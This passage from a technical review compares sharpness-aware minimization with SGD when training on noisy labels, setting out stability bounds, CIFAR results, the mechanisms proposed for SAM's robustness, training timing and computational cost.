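SAM might avoid harmful fits if its stability limit were much stricter than gradient descent's. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) derives such a limit. SAM's uphill move divides the gradient by its length, and the analysis replaces that length with a fixed number a. In a direction of curvature h, SAM then behaves as if the curvature were h + (ρ/a)h², and training is stable only if this value stays below 2/η. With η = 0.1 and ρ/a = 1, the largest stable curvature falls from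 20 for gradient descent to 4 for SAM. Using a fixed number is a crude approximation, because the gradient shrinks near a perfect fit while SAM's actual uphill move keeps the same length.

Chang and Khanna also measure coherence, the degree to which different training examples produce curvature in the same directions. Memorising networks have the lowest coherence, since each example has its own neuron. They conclude that SGD tends to find networks with shared features, that SAM does so even more, and that both are unlikely to reach a memorising network if a simpler fit exists.

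This conflicts with the experiments of Wen and colleagues, in which SAM found a poorly predicting solution on the same kind of data. A calculation for the two networks above, with 100 examples and d = 30, supports the experiments. The largest eigenvalue is 0.22 for the memorising network and about 3 for the general one, so with the full training set at every step the memorising network stays stable at much larger step sizes. Every example has the same curvature along its own gradient in both networks, so with one example per step both become unstable at η = 0.09. Computing SAM's uphill move from the same single example lowers this limit equally for both. Shared features increase the coherence and the largest eigenvalue by the same factor, so the two cancel in the divergence condition for SGD.

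Chang and Khanna's tests don't settle whether flat solutions can fit noisy labels. To compare simple and complex fits, they started training near solutions that already generalised. In longer runs, raising SAM's radius to 0.1 reduced the largest eigenvalue from 6.8 to 3.8, but also halved the coherence that SAM is supposed to favour.

Deng and Pang include the noise from small batches. For squared loss near a perfect fit, the noise in SAM's gradient adds at least 2ρη²λ³/(BG) times the current loss at each step, where λ is the largest eigenvalue, B the batch size and G the length of the gradient. The loss can stay bounded only if this factor is at most 1, which gives

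λ ≤ (BG/(2ρη²))^(1/3)

With B = 128, η = ρ = 0.1 and G = 1, the limit is 40, and doubling the radius ρ lowers it to about 32. Both values are looser than the limit of 20 for full-batch gradient descent. With η = ρ = 0.1, the limit is stricter than 20 only if B·G is below 16. The derivation assumes that the full gradient is negligible compared with the gradients of single examples and that an example's loss is nearly unrelated to its gradient.

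They also trained 900 image classifiers on CIFAR-100 with different batch sizes, step sizes and radii. At all 50 combinations of network, batch size and step size, a larger radius went with a smaller largest eigenvalue, which supports the claim that SAM finds flatter solutions. But across all settings, the factor (B/(2ρη²))^(1/3) had a rank correlation of about +0.9 with test accuracy in both networks, so settings that permit sharper solutions tended to give higher accuracy. This comparison doesn't support premise 1, though it also doesn't isolate the effect of sharpness, because batch size, step size and radius all vary.

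## Deep image classifiers trained on corrupted labels

Researchers have proved where overfitting changes from benign to harmful for linear models and small networks, but for deep image classifiers they have to measure it. Most give a chosen fraction δ of the training images a random wrong label, train the network, and count its errors on test images with correct labels. The best possible classifier would make almost no errors on these test images, so the test error is close to the excess risk.

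When a deep image classifier is trained on corrupted labels, its test accuracy usually rises, peaks and then falls. At first the correctly labelled images dominate the gradient, because they are the majority and their gradients point in similar directions. Once the network has fitted them, their gradients shrink and the mislabelled images dominate. The peak accuracy doesn't measure benign overfitting, because the network has not yet fitted the wrong labels. The final accuracy measures it only if the network has fitted them by the end of training.

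### Ordinary training

The image networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained to interpolation were tempered, and measurements by Foret and colleagues are consistent with this. Foret and colleagues trained ResNet-32, a 32-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with SGD. Its test accuracy was 84.8% with 20% wrong labels, 68.8% with 40%, 48.2% with 60% and 26.2% with 80%. A nearest-neighbour rule that always copied the label of a training image of the right class would score 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The network scored only 5 to 9 points higher, so its error rate rose almost as much as the noise rate.

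These figures are consistent with tempered overfitting but don't prove it, because a single training-set size can't show what happens as n grows. There are also exceptions. In *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) trained networks on Flowers102, a small collection of flower photographs, with 20% wrong labels. Test accuracy didn't fall when the networks began to fit the wrong labels, with either SGD or SAM.

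### SAM against SGD on CIFAR-10

The table compares SGD and SAM in three studies. Foret and colleagues used ResNet-32, as did Xie, Pethick and Cevher (2024) in *SAMPa*. In *NCSAM*, Xu, Deng and Pang (2026) list results for ResNet-18, a wider network, and took their baseline figures from earlier papers. Each cell gives the test accuracy in percent, with SGD first and SAM second.

| Study | 20% wrong labels | 40% | 60% | 80% |
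|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foret and colleagues | 84.8 / 95.1 | 68.8 / 93.4 | 48.2 / 90.5 | 26.2 / 77.9 |
| Xie and colleagues | 88.7 / 92.2 | 84.2 / 89.8 | 76.3 / 83.8 | 44.4 / 48.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | 85.9 / 90.4 | 70.3 / 79.7 | 48.5 / 67.2 | 28.9 / 76.9 |

SAM is more accurate than SGD in every cell, but its lead varies widely. With 60% wrong labels, the lead is 42 points in the first study, 7.5 in the second and 19 in the third. Much of this variation comes from SGD's accuracy, which at that noise level is 48% in two studies and 76% in the other.

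The results most likely differ because the studies measured accuracy at different points in training. Xie and colleagues held out a tenth of the training data and kept the network that scored best on it, so their figures are close to peak accuracy. They also trained SGD for 400 epochs and SAM for 200, to equalise computation, and used label smoothing, which trains a network towards less than full confidence. Foret and colleagues don't state which epoch their figures come from, but their SGD scores are close to the nearest-neighbour scores, which suggests they measured at the end of training. Xu and colleagues' comparison has the same discrepancy within one table. Its two entries for ordinary training come from different papers that used nearly identical networks, and with 60% wrong labels one scores 76% and the other 48.5%.

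In more recent measurements, SAM's peak accuracy is modestly higher than SGD's. Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-100 with 25% and 50% wrong labels. SAM's best accuracy was 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points higher than SGD's in all eight comparisons. With correct labels, SAM's lead for a ResNet-18 was 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on CIFAR-10. Its lead was 2.5 points on Mini-WebVision, a set of web images with naturally occurring label errors. But in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, SAM scored 9.8% on CIFAR-100 with 80% wrong labels, against 12.3% for SGD.

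Test error depends strongly on SAM's radius ρ. Foret and colleagues tested several radii with a variant that trains one network with SAM and then trains a new one on the labels the first predicts. With 40% wrong labels, the error on held-out images with correct labels was 31% for ρ = 0, 26% for ρ = 0.05, 6% for ρ = 0.1, 7% for ρ = 0.2 and 41% for ρ = 0.5. The drop between 0.05 and 0.1 is too sudden to come from a gradual improvement in the solution. Plausibly, the first network still fits most wrong labels at ρ = 0.05 and leaves most of them unfitted at ρ = 0.1.

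### Whether SAM networks fit the wrong labels

The ResNet-32 trained with 60% wrong labels scored 90.5%, while the same kind of network reaches only about 94% when all labels are correct. If the network trained with wrong labels had fitted all of them, its overfitting would be close to benign. Foret and colleagues don't report how many it fitted, so their result alone can't show whether this was the case.

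Luong and colleagues trained networks with SAM on CIFAR-10 with 50% wrong labels. After 200 epochs, the networks had fitted only about 30% of the wrong labels, so they were not interpolating, and their good test accuracy is not an instance of benign overfitting. Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with 40% wrong labels, and its accuracy fell late in training with both SGD and SAM. SAM therefore seems to make networks fit wrong labels later, but accuracy still falls as they do.

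The theorem for the patch network is stronger, because the test error stays near its minimum even after SGD has fitted every wrong label. None of these studies ran the matching experiment on real images, which would involve training a network with SAM, continuing with SGD until it fits all the wrong labels, and comparing it with a network that also fits them all but is trained only with SGD.

### The 17-point gain in peak accuracy

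Baek and colleagues asked why SAM reaches a higher peak test accuracy than SGD. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, using SGD and the per-example form of SAM. Test accuracy peaked at 52.5% with SGD and 69.5% with SAM. Since both peaks came long before the loss converged, the flatness of the final solution can't explain the difference.

Both accuracies are low for this data set. The runs used a constant step size and no data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images), and the network had layer normalisation instead of the usual batch normalisation. Even with correct labels, SAM led by 8 points in this set-up, compared with about 1 point in the experiments of Luong and colleagues. The 17-point figure therefore probably overstates how much SAM would improve a well-tuned run. The experiment is more useful for isolating the cause of the improvement.

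By the chain rule, the gradient for one example is the product of the gradient weight and the Jacobian, which is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. SAM's uphill move changes both factors.

In a linear model, the Jacobian is the input itself, so SAM can only change each example's weight in the gradient. SAM's uphill step lowers every example's margin by ρ‖x‖. If ρ‖x‖ = 1, the weight of an example with margin 3 rises from 0.047 to 0.119, a factor of 2.5. The weight of an example with margin −3, typically a mislabelled one, rises only from 0.953 to 0.982, a factor of 1.03. So correctly labelled examples keep influencing the model after it has fitted them.

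Baek and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 500 examples, 1,000 dimensions and 40% wrong labels, where peak accuracy rose steadily with ρ. As ρ grows without limit, all examples get equal weight and every step adds the average signed input, which is the direction of gradient descent's first step from zero. SAM with one uphill move for the whole training set helped little unless ρ was very large. It then reached a point with a smaller Hessian trace but lower test accuracy, and they found no correlation between the trace and accuracy.

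Andriushchenko and Flammarion had proposed that the same explanation holds for deep networks. To test this, Baek and colleagues built two hybrid rules, each taking one factor from the uphill point and the other from the original weights.

| Training rule | Peak test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5% |
| SAM's change to the gradient weight only | 54.1% |
| SAM's change to the Jacobian only | 69.2% |
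| Full SAM | 69.5% |
| SGD with a penalty on the last layer's weights and inputs | 60.8% |

SAM's change to the Jacobian alone gives 98% of its gain, and its change to the gradient weight alone gives 10%. SAM also raised the relative weight of correctly labelled images in the deep network, but this hardly affected accuracy at the radius that worked best.

### What the uphill move does to the Jacobian

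A network with two weights, v and w, and no activation function shows the effect. Its output is v·w·x. With x = 1, v = w = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the output is 4 and the Jacobian with respect to w is v = 2.

1. If the label is +1, SAM's uphill move lowers both weights by 0.07. The Jacobian for w falls from 2 to 1.93, so SAM pushes w up slightly less than SGD would.
2. If the label is −1, the uphill move raises both weights by 0.07. The Jacobian rises to 2.07, so SAM pushes w down slightly more.
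3. In both cases the change relative to SGD is a small pull towards zero, multiplied by the example's gradient weight.

Baek and colleagues prove the general version for two-layer linear networks, where changing only the Jacobian is approximately the same as SGD with a penalty on the size of the hidden activations and of the last layer's weights. In the example, the gradient weight is 0.018 for the correct label and 0.98 for the wrong one, so nearly all of the gradient comes from mislabelled examples whose labels differ from the network's predictions.

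Smaller weights and activations keep the network's outputs small, which limits how much the loss can differ between examples. In a ten-class problem where no two class scores differ by more than 2, every example's loss lies between 0.80 and 4.2. If scores can differ by 10, the range is 0.0004 to 12.2. With small outputs, correctly labelled images therefore keep a non-negligible loss and gradient even when the network classifies them correctly, and no mislabelled image can dominate the update.

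Measurements on a ResNet-18 partly support the idea that SAM works by shrinking the last layer's weights and inputs. SAM clearly reduced the size of both, and with corrupted labels, adding an explicit penalty on them to SGD recovered about half of SAM's gain. With correct labels, however, the same penalty added only about 1 point, compared with 8 for SAM, so SAM must also do something else.

The result also connects SAM's behaviour in deep networks to the patch network, where SAM switches off the filters that respond to an example's noise. The set of active filters is part of the Jacobian, so the hybrid rule that changes only the Jacobian would keep this mechanism. But Baek and colleagues saw the same pattern in two-layer networks without an activation function, where filters cannot be switched off. SAM can therefore gain without switching off filters, though doing so may contribute to its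 gain on images.

### Smaller updates where the wrong labels dominate

Luong and colleagues explain SAM's robustness by comparing its gradient with SGD's for each weight. They call a weight down-weighted if the ratio of SAM's gradient to SGD's lies between 0 and 1.

The argument uses a linear model and two examples of the same class that share a feature, one of them mislabelled. The model has already learned the class, so the margins are, for example, 2 for the correctly labelled example and −2 for the mislabelled one. Their gradients on the shared feature have opposite signs and sizes 0.12 and 0.88, so the net gradient of 0.76 favours the wrong label. If ρ‖x‖ = 1, SAM changes the sizes to 0.27 and 0.95, and the net gradient falls to 0.68. SAM increases both gradients, but it increases the correctly labelled example's more, so the update towards the wrong label shrinks by 10%.

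This is the same arithmetic that Baek and colleagues use for linear models, applied to the sum over a batch. But they found that the change in gradient weights barely matters in deep networks, so the experiments of Luong and colleagues support the argument more than their theorem does.

In three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% wrong labels, SAM throughout training gave 35–45% of the weights smaller gradients than SGD would. Luong and colleagues then replaced only these gradients with SGD's. With this change, the networks fitted nearly 80% of the wrong labels by the last epoch, compared with about 30% under SAM, while accuracy on the correctly labelled training images stayed about the same. SAM's slow fitting of wrong labels therefore depends on these smaller gradients.

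Another piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Late in training, the gradient on the down-weighted elements had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the gradient from the mislabelled images. But the mislabelled images probably supply most of the gradient by then, so a random 45% of its elements would also have a similarity of about √0.45, or 0.67.

The two accounts can both be right, because Baek and colleagues identify the factor through which SAM acts, while Luong and colleagues identify the part of the update that shrinks. The pull on the last layer's weights and activations could well produce many of the down-weighted elements. Neither paper tests this. A test would require counting the down-weighted elements under the rule that changes only the Jacobian.

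Both groups also used their explanation to change the training rule. Luong and colleagues halved the down-weighted elements again. With 50% wrong labels, this raised the best accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 88.8% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-100. It made almost no difference with correct labels.

Mislabelled images also distort the direction of SAM's uphill move. Xu and colleagues estimate this distortion by temporarily changing the labels of images the network is unsure about, and subtract it from the move. On CIFAR-10 with 60% wrong labels, the corrected rule reached 89.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for SAM.

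The correction is motivated by a noisy-label version of Foret and colleagues' bound, which divides the highest training loss within the radius by 1 − δ. The bound's other term grows with the length of the weight vector. For a network with 11 million weights, ρ = 0.1 and 30,000 correctly labelled images, this term exceeds 1 once that length passes about 0.01. The theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative for real networks, and the support for the method comes from the experiments.

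### SAM early or late in training

Researchers disagree about when in training sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) matters. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues found SAM more useful the earlier it started. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a few epochs of SAM at the very end give nearly the full benefit (*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*).

Zhou and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and switched between optimisers at different epochs. A WideResNet (a ResNet with wider layers) trained with SGD for 175 epochs and SAM for the last 25 had nearly the same test error as one trained with SAM for all 200. In some cases one to five epochs of SAM were enough. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian also dropped sharply after the switch, to about the level reached by full SAM training. Networks trained in the reverse order,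 with SAM for the first 80% of training and SGD for the rest, remained clearly worse and sharper than networks trained entirely with SAM.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. When SAM runs until the end of training, starting it earlier also means more epochs of SAM. The ImageNet result therefore shows that a longer final stretch of SAM helps more, but it doesn't show that early SAM has a lasting effect of its own. The findings still differ on how soon the benefit levels off, which happens after a few epochs on CIFAR and more slowly on ImageNet. This could be because the data sets differ in size or difficulty.

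The reversed experiment conflicts more directly with the patch-network theory, in which the benefit of early SAM survives later SGD training. The CIFAR-100 experiments of Andriushchenko and Flammarion and those of Zhou and colleagues both suggest that, in deep networks, later SGD training undoes most of SAM's benefit.

Zhou and colleagues explain the late benefit through linear stability. With squared loss and gradient noise that follows the curvature of the loss, they prove that SGD can stay at a minimum only if

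‖H‖_F² ≤ B/(η²γ)

where H is the Hessian, B the batch size and γ a measure of how closely the noise follows the curvature. (They take this limit for SGD from earlier work.) For SAM, the left side gains a factor of 1 + (ρ²γ/B)‖H‖_F². A minimum at the edge of what SGD tolerates is thus unstable under SAM, which leaves it exponentially fast and settles at a flatter one in the same valley.

With B = 128, η = 0.1 and γ = 1, the limit on ‖H‖_F is 113 for SGD and only slightly lower, 103, for SAM with ρ = 0.05. But the theorem assumes that the uphill step is not normalised. With normalisation, a gradient of length 0.1 gives an effective radius of 0.5, which lowers the limit to 48. This may be why SAM has such a strong effect late in training, when gradients are small.

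The same theory can't explain why SGD undoes the benefit of early SAM. A flat minimum is also stable for SGD, so a network that SAM had brought to one could stay there under SGD. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover early SAM.

These comparisons mostly concern correct labels. With wrong labels, the timing is likely to differ, because SAM's gain in peak accuracy arises before the network fits them. In Luong and colleagues' experiments, SGD and SAM differed most after epoch 100, when both began to fit the wrong labels. A network trained with SGD until the last few epochs would already have memorised most of the wrong labels. Switching to SAM might then make it forget some, since SAM moves away from sharp solutions, but SAM would have to undo the memorisation instead of slowing it.

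### Larger networks gain more

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Influence of Overparameterization on Sharpness-aware Minimization*, compared SAM with standard optimisers on eight tasks, from image and text classification to video games, while varying network size. SAM was hardly better in small networks, but its lead grew with the number of weights in every task. Label noise made the effect much stronger. At the highest noise rate, SAM's lead in accuracy rose from 5% in small networks to nearly 50% in large ones.

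They suggest two reasons. A larger network has more perfect fits, including flatter ones, for SAM to choose from. The best radius also grows with the network, which strengthens SAM's bias. Part of this growth comes from scale, because a move of length ρ spread over d weights changes each weight by about ρ/√d. With 100 times as many weights, a fixed radius moves each one a tenth as far.

SAM's lead stopped growing with network size when Shin and colleagues removed weight decay or early stopping. Early stopping matters for benign overfitting because it picks a network from before it has overfitted. The growth is therefore evidence about well-regularised networks and doesn't show that large networks fit wrong labels harmlessly under SAM.

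Other results qualify the claim that SAM needs an overparameterised model. Baek and colleagues found that SAM raised peak accuracy even in linear models with more examples than weights, and that its lead over SGD in a ResNet-18 grew with more training data. With 50% wrong labels, Luong and colleagues found that widening a ResNet-18 increased SAM's lead but lowered the accuracy of both optimisers. With 30% wrong labels, however, Baek and colleagues found that both improved as the width increased from a quarter of the standard size to the full size.

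### What SAM costs

SAM computes two gradients per step and can't start the second until it has finished the first, so an epoch takes about twice as long as with SGD. The per-example version is even slower in practice because each image needs its own perturbed copy of the weights, so the network can't process a batch in one pass.

To compensate for SAM's extra computation, Foret and colleagues allowed SGD twice as many epochs and reported SGD's best result. On CIFAR-100 with correct labels, a WideResNet still had an error of 18.8% with SGD and 16.5% with SAM. On ImageNet, extending the training of a ResNet-101 from 200 to 400 epochs raised its error from 20.9% to 22.3% without SAM but lowered it from 19.4% to 19.0% with SAM.

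The timing results suggest one way to save computation. If SAM runs only in the last 25 of 200 epochs, training costs as much as 225 epochs of SGD, compared with 400 for SAM throughout. Xie and colleagues instead calculate the two gradients at the same time on two processors:

1. They estimate where the weights will be after the current update, using the gradient that they already have for the uphill move.
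2. While one processor computes the update's gradient, the other computes a gradient at the estimated position, on the next batch of images.
3. The second gradient then supplies the uphill direction for the next update.

The total computation is the same as for SAM, but the training time can approach that of SGD if communication between the processors is fast. A version that also mixes some of the second gradient into the update was slightly more accurate than SAM on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, reaching 84.4% against SAM's 83.8% at a noise rate of 60%.

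The second processor has to use the next batch because both of SAM's gradients must come from the same images. In tests by Xie and colleagues, taking the uphill direction from a different batch could make SAM worse than the ordinary optimiser. This would be expected if the uphill move works by interfering with memorisation of the images used to compute it.
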